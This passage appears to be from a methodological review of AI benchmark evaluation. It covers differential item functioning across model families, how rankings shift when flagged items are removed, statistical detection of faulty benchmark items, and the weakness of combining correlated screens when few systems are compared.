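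Family effects were much more consistent for groups of items, such as an MMLU subject or a BBH task. For each family, the researchers used one half to pick the two groups that favoured it most and the two that favoured it least. In 58 of 60 cases, the direction was the same in the other half. Each group had at least 20 items, so errors in single items partly cancelled out.

Psychometricians found a similar instability in tests of people. Hoover and Kolen (1984) compared random samples of fifth-graders in *The Reliability of Six Item Bias Indices* and found the indices fairly unreliable with 200 minority and 200 majority students. *Accounting for statistical artifacts in item bias research* studied American high school seniors and repeated its analyses on samples of 1,500 from each group. It also compared random groups of white students with each other to see how much apparent bias arose by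 chance.

A flag can also fail to repeat because the DIF has changed. Shear points out that conditions during a test can affect some test-takers more than others, and that DIF varies between administrations if those conditions vary. Changing the system prompt between evaluations could change DIF among AI systems in the same way.

### A blinded look at the items

If certain kinds of content cause DIF, high-DIF items should differ visibly from other items. Zheng and Yang chose 50 items per benchmark that were in the top 20% for DIF in both halves. They paired each with an item outside the top 20% in both halves, from the same subject and of similar difficulty, which gave 250 pairs.

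Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, labelled all 500 items without being told which group each item belonged to. They recorded which of ten features each item involved, such as quantitative reasoning, specialist knowledge, wordplay or negation, and rated its reasoning steps, context and ambiguity. The researchers had decided in advance to count a feature as an explanation only if both models' labels showed a significant difference of at least eight percentage points, in the same direction and in at least three benchmarks.

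No feature met these conditions. The largest difference was in spatial and temporal reasoning, which one annotator found 9.6 points less often in the high-DIF items. The other annotator found a difference of only 0.8 points. Among the 158 items that favoured the same family in both halves, the researchers found no link between the features and the favoured family that remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

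This design avoids the hindsight problem of the expert review in the chatbot study, but it can only detect large differences in broad features. Even the 9.6-point difference was not significant after correction, so the audit would probably have missed a feature that was five points more common in high-DIF items. Both annotators are OpenAI models and may make the same mistakes, and the researchers did not check their labels against human experts. The annotators also did not solve the items, so they could not detect a wrong answer key.

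The audit still matters for anyone who plans to explain flagged items by reading them. These items had repeatable DIF, but a blinded comparison found nothing obvious that set them apart. A reader who knows which family each item favours can probably think of a plausible explanation for most of them.

### What happened to the rankings

Zheng and Yang then asked whether leaving out the high-DIF items would change how the models rank. Using models from one half of the uploaders, they grouped the items into cells by subject and easiness and kept the 50% of items in each cell with the least DIF. They gave the remaining items extra weight so that each cell counted as much as before. They scored the other half's models on these items, then swapped the halves, so neither a model's own responses nor those of its uploader's other models affected which items counted towards its score.

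Any shorter test will reorder some models, so the researchers also drew 1,000 random subsets with the same number of items from each cell. The excess is the reversal rate on the low-DIF items minus the median rate on the random subsets.

The overall order barely changed. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, was between 0.900 and 0.948. The table shows the results for pairs whose full scores were within one percentage point of each other.

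| Benchmark | Pairs from different families | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random subsets | Excess (points) | Excess for pairs from one family (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 | 10.5 |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 | 10.3 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 | 10.2 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 | −0.8 |

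On MMLU-Pro, nearly half of the close pairs from different families changed places, so the original order barely predicted the order on the low-DIF items. This happened because small average effects are enough to reverse a small gap. Leaving out the high-DIF items raised the Gemma models' MMLU scores by 2.04 points on average, twice the largest gap between any pair in the table. The same models lost 0.51 points on HellaSwag, and no family gained on every benchmark.

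WinoGrande has only 1,267 items, so one percentage point is about 13 answers, compared with about 120 on MMLU-Pro. This helps explain why even random subsets reversed a third of its close pairs. Noise doesn't fully explain the lack of extra reversals beyond those in random subsets, because the two reversal rates were still almost the same, at 10.6% and 10.3%, when the researchers included pairs up to five points apart. WinoGrande's family effects repeated across the halves, so repeatable DIF doesn't necessarily change a ranking.

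The size of the excess depends on how the analyst adjusts for ability. When Zheng and Yang fitted a multidimensional IRT model directly instead of using the patterns, the excess fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BBH, but it remained significant on the same four benchmarks. It also persisted under nine changes to the pool of models, such as leaving out each family in turn.

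Other changes to a benchmark can reorder models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) built 1,000-item tests with different mixes of subjects and found that the mix could reverse the order of two models even when the overall ranking held. According to *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), which model comes first can depend on a configuration choice that evaluators rarely report.

### Why models from one family also changed places

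Two Llama models from different uploaders share a family label, so the estimated family effect on each item is the same for both. If family effects were the whole explanation, removing high-DIF items would reorder such pairs no more often than removing a random subset of items. In four benchmarks, removing high-DIF items reordered them about ten percentage points more often.

A likely reason is that choosing items by DIF also changes the mix of abilities that the benchmark tests. Suppose half of a 1,000-item benchmark uses an unusual format, and these items have the most DIF because some model families were trained on that format. One Llama model passes 70% of the unusual items and 60% of the others, or 65% overall. Another passes 64% and 65%, or 64.5% overall. Without the unusual items, the second model leads by five points. A random subset would keep roughly equal numbers of both kinds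 of item and usually preserve the order.

Family labels are also coarse. The Llama label covers several generations of models, and an item that appears to favour the whole family may favour only one generation. Removing that item would then affect some Llama models more than others.

Zheng and Yang tried to separate these explanations. When they compared the low-DIF items with random subsets that also matched them on discrimination, an excess of 14.2 to 24.0 points remained for pairs from different families, so a loss of discriminating items is not the cause. They then looked for replacement items with nearly the same weights on all the patterns. On MMLU-Pro, BBH and MMLU, close replacements existed for less than 0.3% of the low-DIF items, measured by scoring weight. Zheng and Yang therefore could not vary DIF while keeping the mix of abilities fixed.

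Pairs from different families reversed even more often, by another 6.7 to 18.0 points in those four benchmarks. This additional excess is specific to families, but the researchers added the comparison after seeing the main results.

### Which checks work with ten or twenty systems

An evaluator with twenty systems cannot repeat the comparison of two halves. Open models have many uploaders per family, but only Anthropic releases Claude models, so an evaluator cannot split them by owner. The closest substitute is to compare older releases with newer ones.

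Even with a suitable split, the estimates would be too noisy. On MMLU, each half contained at least 330 models and the family effects had a correlation of about 0.5, so signal and noise had about equal variance. If noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of models, splitting the 192 systems that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected would give a correlation of about 0.2, and splitting twenty systems would give about 0.03. With 400 items, chance produces correlations of 0.05 in either direction, so an evaluator with twenty systems could not tell whether there was any repeatable DIF. Safety items may have larger family effects than MMLU questions, but the effects would have to be several times larger to change this conclusion.

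The adjustment for ability does not carry over to small evaluations either. A matrix with twenty systems contains at most twenty patterns, and adjusting for all of them would reproduce every response exactly and leave no DIF to find. A small evaluation must instead use a few scores chosen in advance, such as separate scores for harmful requests and copyright items.

Checks on the ranking need fewer systems because they use the variation between items. The simplest is a paired test of two systems on the same items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that there were too few items for a conventional paired test of 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in an MMLU-Pro top ten, or 6 of the 9 after allowing for similarities between questions in the same subject.

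An evaluator can also leave out one group of items at a time. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise how urgently a patient needs care, did this for each source of its questions. Leaving out one source, a set of Reddit posts, moved GPT-5-mini from third place to eighth. The published rank correlations are consistent with a pool of only 12 models.

Comparing the removal of flagged items with the removal of random items also works for small pools. Suppose an evaluation has 398 items, of which system A passes 350 and system B passes 347. An analyst flags 13 items, of which A passes 12 and B passes 5. Without those items, A has 338 passes and B has 342, so B now ranks first. The order reverses when the leader's advantage on the removed items is greater than its advantage on the whole test.

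If the two systems gave different results on 41 of the 398 items, removing 13 random items would reverse their ranking less than 1% of the time. The ranking therefore depends on these particular items, but this doesn't show that the new order is better. If the flags reflect a real difference between the developers, removing the items hides something that A does more safely. The original lead of three items was also weak evidence. A paired test with 41 differing results needs a lead of about 13 to be significant, so the evaluator should have called the two systems tied from the start.

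Removing items is riskier with a small pool because the systems being scored are also the ones used to flag items. If A's systems happened to do well on an item, it is likely to be flagged in A's favour, and removing it discards that good result. Chance flags in the other direction may cancel this out, but with only 13 flags they often won't. Zheng and Yang avoided this problem by using other uploaders' models to choose the items, but they still say their results do not justify removing items from a benchmark.

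International school tests use an alternative to deletion. In PISA, which ranks countries by the performance of their 15-year-olds, analysts keep an item that behaves unusually in one country but estimate separate parameters for it there. The item still helps to compare students within that country but contributes little to comparing the country with others. As with deletion, analysts must decide which items to treat as unusual. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for Measurement Bias*, note that PISA lowered its threshold for misfit from 0.3 in 2015 to 0.12 in 2022 without clearly explaining why. Their own analysis of the 2022 data, which covers 277,138 students in 37 countries, still has to assume that most items work the same way in most countries in order to rank the countries.

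## How often flagged items prove faulty

Removing or correcting a flagged item makes sense only if the item is probably faulty. A few studies have checked statistical flags against the judgments of experts or other reviewers. These studies look for items that are bad for every system, such as those with a wrong answer key. In their best results, more than four in five of the top-ranked flagged items were faulty. Those figures can't be applied to DIF flags, which indicate a different kind of problem and rest on a weaker comparison.

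### Signs that an item is bad for every system

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) analysed nine benchmarks with results from 40 to 91 models each. Under the Rasch model, a more able system is more likely to pass each item, so any two items should correlate positively across systems. An item that has low or negative correlations with the others breaks this pattern, as happens when its answer key is wrong.

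The researchers tried three statistics of this kind and chose the *tetrachoric correlation* for their expert review. It assumes that each system has a hidden continuous score on each item and passes if the score exceeds a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation between two items is the correlation their hidden scores would need to have to produce the observed passes and fails. An item is suspect if its average correlation with the other items is low.

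Sound items can also correlate negatively if they depend on conflicting abilities, as Truong and colleagues show mathematically. Safety evaluations that mix harmful and harmless requests can easily have this problem, so an evaluator should calculate the correlations separately for each kind of request.

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, measure how well the results on one item predict the results on another. They fit the best curve that never falls, take the share of variance it explains, and attach the sign of the association. This gives the *signed isotonic $R^2$*. Suppose 20 systems attempt two items: ten pass both, six fail both, two pass only the first, and two pass only the second. The ordinary correlation is 0.58, and the curve explains the square of that, or 34% of the variance. For pass-or-fail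 items the measure therefore stays close to an ordinary correlation, and the flexible curve matters mainly for items with graded scores.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look at the strongest systems directly. They use a four-parameter model,

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=c_j+\frac{d_j-c_j}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $c_j$ is the pass rate of very weak systems and $d_j$ is the pass rate of very strong ones. They estimate the abilities first, from items that agree with the overall order of the systems. Then they fit each item twice, once with $d_j=1$ and once with $d_j=0$. If the second version fits better, systems agree with the answer key less often as they get stronger, and the item is suspect.

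### How many flags were right

Truong and colleagues had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. Two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, a native speaker checked a Thai exam, and the safety benchmark AIR-Bench was checked by one of its original authors. The highest share of questions with a clear fault on any benchmark was 42 of 50 (84%).

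Such a figure is hard to interpret without the share of faulty items in the whole benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues had earlier revised GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and labelled 88 of 997 questions as invalid, but their revision covered only ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys. When Truong and colleagues also counted grading errors, they found about 30 of the first 100 questions faulty, 28 of them because of grading errors. At that rate, a random selection of 50 GSM8K questions would contain about 15 faulty ones.

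Land and Bikel tested 114 models on seven benchmarks, four of which ask a model to judge which of several responses is better. Of their top 200 flagged items, 95% had a wrong reference answer, not counting items they class as *subjective*, where more than one answer is defensible. Across all 874 flagged items, 81% were either wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. By these figures, roughly 6.6% of all items were wrong or subjective, and the method flagged a little over half of those and about 1% of the sound items.

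The fault labels in this study came from GPT-5.4, an AI model that assessed arguments for and against each reference answer. Strong models wrote these arguments, and the method flags items on which strong models reject the reference answer, so the labels and the flags could share the same mistakes. Land and Bikel partly addressed this by reading every strongly flagged item themselves, except those in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes upheld a reference answer when "subjective" would have been a more accurate label.

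Hardy and colleagues report a different measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They took their fault labels from Truong and colleagues and Vendrow and colleagues. These labels may favour methods based on correlations, because Truong and colleagues' reviewers concentrated on the items with the lowest correlations. Faulty items that nobody reviewed would count as good.

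| Study | Statistic | Systems | Source of the fault labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Average tetrachoric correlation | 40 to 91 | Expert reviewers, or public reference works for general questions | Up to 84% of the top 50 were faulty |
| Land and Bikel | Fit with $d_j=0$ against $d_j=1$ | 114 | GPT-5.4, with a check by hand of the strongest flags | 95% of the top 200 were faulty |
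| Hardy and colleagues | Signed isotonic $R^2$ | 50 or more | Labels from two earlier studies | AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 |

An ordinary correlation between items reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 on the same three benchmarks, so an evaluator loses little by using the simplest statistic.

None of these methods can flag an item that every system fails, because such an item has no correlation with anything. Land and Bikel separately read the 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the reference answer, and judged 22 mislabelled and five subjective. Any evaluator can do this check without statistics, but with a dozen systems, a unanimous failure may just mean that the item is hard.

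### What happens with fewer models

Truong and colleagues repeated their GSM8K analysis with random subsets of models. With fewer models, the share of the top 50 flagged items that were actually faulty fell and became more variable. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

Land and Bikel published figures for smaller pools, rounded here. The table shows the share of the top 100 flagged items whose reference answers were wrong, again leaving out subjective items. The last column gives that share when items are ranked only by how many of the ten most capable models disagreed with the reference answer.

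| Models | Four-parameter method | Disagreement among the ablest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With 15 models, the elaborate method is hardly better than counting, and with seven it is slightly worse. Both still work surprisingly well because a wrong answer key is a large fault. Nearly all the strong models give answers that differ from the key, and every model in the pool adds evidence of the error.

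The figures are optimistic for a typical small evaluation. Land and Bikel removed models at regular intervals along the ability scale, so even the pool of seven models ranged from weak to strong, and they had already excluded models with very similar answers. The top 100 flags are also only about 0.5% of the more than 19,000 items they analysed, which is equivalent to two items in a 400-item evaluation. If 6.6% of those 400 items were faulty, there would be about 26 faulty items, so flagging 100 items would produce at least 74 wrong flags.

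With six models, the flags can depend heavily on which models the evaluator chose. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models by strength, ran each 20 times per question, and flagged questions where the success rate did not rise with strength. On GSM8K they flagged 3.8% of the questions with one generation of Qwen models, 8.9% with the next generation, and 28.1% with a mix of model families. On GPQA they flagged between 48% and 58%, depending on the models.

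Half of GPQA is unlikely to be faulty. Land and Bikel flagged only six of the 165 questions they analysed from its most carefully checked part, and they attribute even those to strong models choosing the same tempting wrong answer. As with the chatbot runs, a more likely explanation for the flags is that twenty runs make one model's quirk look statistically certain, and a single quirk is enough to break the expected order. Hu and colleagues present their flags as a guide for review, not as confirmed defects.

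### Why these figures do not apply to DIF

An item can correlate well with the rest of the evaluation and still favour one developer. If the safer systems from each developer pass it more often, its correlations will be positive even if it is much easier for one developer's systems. Hardy and colleagues state that their method does not detect differential item functioning (DIF).

A DIF test also has less evidence than a check for a wrong answer key. With 15 systems, the check can use results from all 15, but the DIF test has to compare perhaps eight systems with seven. DIF is the difference that remains after matching on ability, and it is usually smaller than the effect of a wrong key.

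The two kinds of fault can overlap. On one GSM8K question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". This grading is wrong for every system, but only systems that write the cents lose points. If one developer's systems do so habitually, the item will show DIF. Wrong answer keys can have the same effect if a system has learned them. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model trained to rate responses, agreed with 78% of the apparently wrong reference answers, while similar models agreed with 38%. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them.

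These studies do not let us calculate how often a DIF flag identifies a faulty item, because none of them has expert labels for faults that affect only one group. The closest equivalent among the DIF studies is the native speakers' rating of the MultiJail translations, but it covered only translation quality, so large gaps on well-translated prompts were not necessarily false alarms. The chemistry experts in the chatbot study read only flagged questions, and the blinded audit by Zheng and Yang checked for broad features of content rather than faults.

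### The share of flags that are right

Without such labels, an evaluator can still work out what share of flags to expect to be right. Let $\pi$ be the share of items that are faulty, $w$ the power of the test and $\alpha$ its false-flag rate. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{\pi w}{\pi w+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

Suppose that 5% of the items in a 400-item evaluation are faulty, and that the test has 30% power and a 5% false-flag rate. The test flags six of the 20 faulty items and 19 of the 380 fair ones, so six of the 25 flagged items, or 24%, are faulty.

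Comparing only a few systems lowers the power to detect faulty items, and so lowers the share of flagged items that are faulty. The next table assumes that each faulty item is one logit easier for one of two groups, that about half the systems pass it, and that the systems are independent and perfectly matched on ability. With $n$ systems in each group, the standard error of the difference in difficulty is then $2\sqrt{2/n}$ logits.

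| Systems in each group | Power | Flags that are right if 5% of items are faulty | Flags that are right if 20% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 13% | 41% |
| 10 | 20% | 17% | 50% |
| 20 | 35% | 27% | 64% |
| 50 | 71% | 43% | 78% |
| 100 | 94% | 50% | 82% |

With six systems in each group and 5% of the items faulty, seven out of eight flags are wrong, so deleting every flagged item would mostly remove fair ones. The flags can still help evaluators decide what to read first, because a flagged item is more than twice as likely to be faulty as a randomly chosen one. But the test misses 86% of the faulty items, so evaluators should read unflagged items too.

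A stricter threshold raises the share of flags that are correct but leaves very few flags. With ten systems in each group and a false-flag rate of 0.1%, 44% of the flags would be correct instead of 17%. But power would drop to 1.5%, so the analyst could expect to find only 0.3 of the 20 faulty items in the 400-item evaluation.

False-flag rates can also be higher than the analyst intended. In the MultiJail simulations, power was about 36% and the false-flag rate was 11%. At those rates, if 5% of the prompts were faulty, only about 15% of the flags would be right.

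Land and Bikel's better result is largely due to their low false-flag rate. Their share of faulty items was about the same as in the 5% column, but they flagged only 1% of the sound items. Even with an AUC of 0.87, close to Hardy and colleagues' results, most flags can be wrong. If the scores of sound and faulty items follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of the sound items catches 48% of the faulty ones. With 5% of the items faulty, a third of the flags would be right.

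The analyst doesn't know the share of faulty items in advance, but can get a rough idea of it from the number of flags. Stewart and colleagues found 50 item-level flags under separate HarmBench scores. Chance would produce about 20, which suggests that about 60% of the flags reflected real DIF. The true share is probably lower, because many of the systems were related. Real DIF is not always a fault, so somebody still has to read the items.

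### What to look for in a flagged safety item

The reviewer needs the prompt, the scoring rule and all the systems' responses, because a grading error that can't be seen in the prompt may be obvious in the responses. As with the chemistry review, it also helps to mix in unflagged items without telling the reviewer which items were flagged.

An AI model can do a first review of flagged items. When Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of the questions it called invalid were invalid. But o1 could solve those questions and check the answer key. There is often no answer to check when judging whether a response is safe, and an AI reviewer may just apply its own developer's policy.

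The first check is whether the request is clearly harmful. One AIR-Bench prompt, written in heavy dialect, asks for a character who is a "bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" is slang for a woman, and the item tests whether the system produces a negative stereotype. Systems that failed to recognize the slang wrote about actual birds and did better. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks in Land and Bikel's study, includes the question "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", and its reference answer is a refusal. If informed people would disagree about what a safe response is, or if the reference answer is plainly wrong, the item is faulty for every system. It will also look like DIF if one developer's systems interpret the prompt differently from the others.

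Next, the reviewer should apply the scoring rule to the responses by hand. Another AIR-Bench prompt is about how a family restaurant in Mumbai could start keeping its accounts digitally. The grader passed any response that mentioned consulting a professional, whatever else it contained. A developer whose systems routinely add that sentence would gain an advantage unrelated to safety. A rubric can also wrongly penalise a refusal because the system adds general background. Regrading the responses under a corrected rule will show whether the gap between the developers disappears.

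If the gap is between languages, a native speaker should compare the translation with the original for meaning and tone, and check whether the English version is the unusual one.

Copyright items need a different check, because a system that never memorised the text can pass without refusing. The reviewer should sort the passing responses into refusals and failed attempts to reproduce the text. If one developer's passes are mostly failed attempts, the item measures what that developer's systems memorised, and the evaluator should either score refusal directly or report the item as a test of reproduction.

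Sometimes the prompt, translation and grading are all sound, and the systems respond differently because their developers allow different things. One developer's systems might explain the risks of combining two recreational drugs, while another's refuse to discuss the subject. Land and Bikel's "subjective" label covers similar cases, where the disagreement reflects a legitimate difference in standards. Such a policy difference should appear on several items about the same subject, and the developer's published usage rules may confirm it.

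An item is not faulty just because developers have different policies on its subject. If the evaluation has a clear standard for that subject, the item correctly shows which developer meets it and should stay. If the evaluation has no such standard, the evaluator needs to set one or report the developers' results on that subject separately.

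## What agreement between several analyses adds

Because many flags from small comparisons are wrong, analysts often run several analyses and check whether they agree. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *JMedEthicBench*, a benchmark of Japanese conversations in which a user leads a model step by step towards an unethical medical request. They tested whether the benchmark favoured the model families used to build it.

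To filter the questions, the researchers gave 3,350 candidates to five models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and kept 1,935 that at least two of the models refused. Models from four of these families then wrote the conversations. Models from the same family may tend to refuse the same questions, so the filter could have raised the five families' scores above what their safety justified.

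### Four checks on the same scores

Two AI judges scored each response from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five filtering families with three models from outside them: Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2.

The researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that both filtered questions and took the test. It scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36, which they count as evidence against favouritism. But the Claude average of 8.81 implies that the third Claude model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored about 8.0. Sonnet 4 therefore came second of three, which is compatible with almost any amount of favouritism.

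Next they compared family averages. The three outside models averaged 6.17. Claude (8.81) and GPT (8.75) were far above that, Qwen (6.27) was about level, and Gemini (5.66) and DeepSeek (5.62) were below. Without Claude and GPT, the filtering families averaged 5.96. But that average leaves out the two highest-scoring families, which favouritism is most likely to have helped.

The researchers also tested the overall gap of about 1.1 points between the 15 models and the three. The gap was highly significant (p < 0.001) when they tested it question by question across 2,345 conversations. They considered it more appropriate to compare models, since adding questions doesn't increase the number of models. A Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the models' ranks, gave p = 0.30. A bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the models, gave a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 2.11 points, which just excludes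 zero. In their conclusion, the researchers cite the p-value of 0.30 as support but don't mention that the interval excludes zero.

Finally, they checked whether models did better on conversations that their own family had written. For Claude, Gemini and Qwen, they compared 300 such conversations with 300 from other families, after adjusting each score:

$$r_{iq}=y_{iq}-\bar y_i-\bar y_q$$

Here $y_{iq}$ is model $i$'s score on conversation $q$, $\bar y_i$ is the model's average, and $\bar y_q$ is the conversation's average over all models. No family did better on its own conversations. The differences for Gemini (−0.05) and Qwen (−0.09) were not significant, while the difference for Claude was −1.11 (p < 0.001).

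Subtracting the model's average also removes any advantage the model has on every question, including any general advantage from the filter, which applied to the whole benchmark. The Claude result could also arise if Claude wrote easier conversations. Other models would score higher on them, while Claude models near the top of the scale would have little room to improve, so their adjusted scores would drop even if familiarity had helped them.

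Liu and colleagues conclude that "convergent evidence from multiple analyses" points to real differences in safety. They acknowledge that the filtering and tested models share training lineage, and that three outside models give the comparison little power. But all four checks use the same responses and judges, and the first three use the same model averages. None includes an outside measure of the models' safety, so they can't distinguish safety from favouritism. A better check would have Grok, GLM and Kimi filter a second set of questions. If Claude and GPT led by less on that set, the original filter probably helped them.

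### Why p = 0.30 with three models is weak evidence

The published averages imply that the 15 models' scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the three outside models vary as much, the standard error of the gap is

$$1.5\sqrt{\frac{1}{15}+\frac{1}{3}}\approx0.95$$

If the filter gave its families a full extra point and the groups were otherwise equally safe, a conventional test would detect the gap only about 17% of the time. A non-significant result would therefore occur 83% of the time with this favouritism and 95% of the time without it. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should still put the chance of favouritism at 47% after seeing such a result. The test would detect the favouritism 80% of the time only if the filter added about 2.9 points, which is nearly the entire 3.2-point gap between the best and worst of the five families.

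A second non-significant test on the same scores would hardly change the 47%, because if chance variation in those scores makes one test miss the gap, the other will usually miss it too.

### Four rules for combining flags

An analyst who uses several screens has to decide which items to keep on the list of suspected problems. The *any* rule keeps an item if at least one screen flags it. The *majority* rule keeps it if more than half do, and the *all* rule keeps it only if every screen does. In *sequential filtering*, the analyst runs the first screen on every item and each later screen only on the items that the previous one flagged.

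How well each rule works depends on whether the screens make the same mistakes. If two screens each flag a sound item with probability $\alpha$ and their false flags have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that both flag it is

$$\alpha^2+\rho\,\alpha(1-\alpha)$$

The table applies this to an evaluation with 400 sound and 20 faulty items, assuming the same correlation for both kinds. Each screen flags 5% of the sound items and 30% of the faulty ones. One screen alone therefore flags 20 sound items and 6 faulty ones, so 23% of its flags are correct.

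| Correlation | Sound items flagged by both | Faulty items flagged by both | Flags right, both required | Sound items flagged by either | Faulty items flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 64% | 39 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 27% | 29.5 | 8.1 |
| 0.8 | 16.2 | 5.2 | 24% | 23.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 23% | 20 | 6 |

Requiring both screens to flag an item leaves only one of the 20 false flags if the screens err independently, but all 20 if they always err together. Even at a correlation of 0.5, this requirement raises the share of correct flags only from 23% to 27%, and it misses a third of the faulty items that one screen would have found.

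The any rule finds more faulty items but adds false flags, much as rating each MultiJail prompt by its most extreme language did.

With three independent screens, the majority rule would wrongly flag about three of the 400 sound items. But if two of the screens are practically the same test, their shared result always decides the majority, and the number goes back up to 20.

Sequential filtering gives the same list as the all rule if the thresholds stay the same. It can do better if the second screen uses new systems. The analyst can then divide the 5% significance level by the 26 items still flagged instead of the original 420, so an item needs a p-value below 0.0019 instead of 0.00012. Dividing by 26 is invalid if the second screen reuses the original responses, because the first screen already selected the items that look most extreme in them.

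Published studies often combine a significance test with a minimum effect size. *Psychometric properties of a short knowledge test*, a study of Chinese nurses, treated two significance tests as complementary and did not require both to be significant, but it required a difference of at least one logit. *Ordinal measurement invariance of three retained GAEU-1 dimensions*, which compared students in Chile and Ecuador, found significant DIF in eight items. None reached the required gain in $R^2$ of 0.02, though one would have passed a threshold of 0.01. According to the study, this should not be taken as proof of zero DIF.

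In large samples, an effect-size condition removes trivial differences. With six systems in each group, a difference must be about 2.4 logits to reach significance, so requiring a minimum of one logit excludes no additional items.

### How independent the additional evidence is

The Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression use different formulas, but they usually start from the same pass/fail results and the same matching score, so a flaw in that score distorts both analyses.

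In the HarmBench study by Stewart and colleagues, using separate matching scores removed nearly all the family-wise flags from both screens. Changing the score affected the results far more than changing the test did, so agreement between the tests did not protect against a poor matching score.

The table orders five possible additions from the least to the most independent.

| Addition | What it changes | Errors that can remain |
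|---|---|---|
| A second test on the same data | The formula | A poor matching score, wrong grades, unusual systems |
| Another matching score | Which systems count as equally able | Wrong grades, unusual systems |
| Other judges | The grades | Unusual systems, mistakes the judges share |
| New systems | The systems and their responses | Faulty grading rules, traits inherited from older systems |
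| Expert reading | The kind of evidence | Hindsight, if the reader knows the flags |

Agreement between analyses adds little, but a second test is still worth running because disagreement can reveal a mistake in the analysis, as it probably did in the chatbot study, where the results went in opposite directions. Changing the matching score shows which flags depend on the choice of score, but, as Wallin and Huang note, it can't establish which score is right.

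Checking grades with other judges matters more for single items than for whole evaluations. In JMedEthicBench, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.975 between the two judges' average scores for the 22 models, but only 0.643 between their scores for single conversation turns. Errors in single grades largely cancel out in a model's average, but not in a DIF test, which uses only one grade per system if each system answers the item once. In the same study, people scored 327 responses, and their scores were within two points of the judges' average 76.5% of the time. On a ten-point scale, people and judges that close could still often disagree about whether a response should pass.

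Only adding new systems tests whether a result depends on the quirks of the original ones. If two groups of six independent systems are compared on an item with a true fault of one logit, a second comparison with new systems and the same group sizes would show a difference in the same direction about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair item. Agreement in direction therefore multiplies the odds of a real fault by about 1.6. If 5% of items are faulty, the earlier formula for the share of flags that are right gives a flag from the first comparison a 13% chance of being right. Agreement would raise this to about 19%, and a difference in the opposite direction would lower it to about 5%, roughly the same as for an item picked at random.

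An expert who reads the items can find a mistranslation or a wrong grading rule without any statistics, and these errors don't depend on which systems happened to pass. Expert reading is therefore the most independent check to add to the statistical screens, provided that the expert doesn't know which items the screens flagged or which developer those items favour.

### Studies that measured agreement

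*Differential item functioning between English, German, and Spanish PROMIS® physical function* (Plessen, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) reports 272 DIF analyses of the same data. About 3,600 people in the United States, Germany and Argentina had answered 35 questions about physical abilities, such as swimming laps or walking across a balance beam. The analyses differed in which countries they compared, whether they adjusted for age, how they estimated ability, and what criterion they used to flag an item.

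Across the 272 analyses, the number of flagged items ranged from zero to all 35. The flagging rule mattered most. By the published counts, the 96 analyses that used likelihood ratio tests flagged an item about 74% of the time, while the 176 that used effect sizes did so about 5% of the time. Age adjustment and the method of estimating ability made little difference. One reasonable analyst could therefore report that every item has differential item functioning (DIF), and another that none does.

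The 176 analyses flagged four items most often, in 60%, 53%, 34% and 10% of cases, and never flagged 22 others. These percentages depend on which analyses the researchers included, so they are not probabilities that an item has DIF. For example, three of the four country comparisons involved Argentina, so an item that worked differently only there could be flagged in at most 75% of the analyses, even if every rule detected the difference. The analyses are also not independent, because several of the rules are closely related, such as three versions of $R^2$ that use the same model fits. The four items are still good candidates for a closer look.

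Simulations can show whether the flagged items are actually faulty, because the researchers know which items have DIF. In the *Proceedings of the 4th Annual PROMIS® Health Organization Conference*, Kaat and Schalet compared five methods in 28 simulations of a 20-item test with four faulty items. The two most sensitive methods also flagged fair items. The other three rarely detected non-uniform DIF, and two of them, including the usual $R^2$ criterion, also missed some uniform DIF. Requiring all five to agree would therefore discard nearly all the non-uniform faults, including those the sensitive methods found.

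### Combining evidence with e-values

*E-values* let analysts combine analyses without knowing how closely their errors are related. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when an item is fair. A fair item's e-value therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 and at most a 1% chance of reaching 100.

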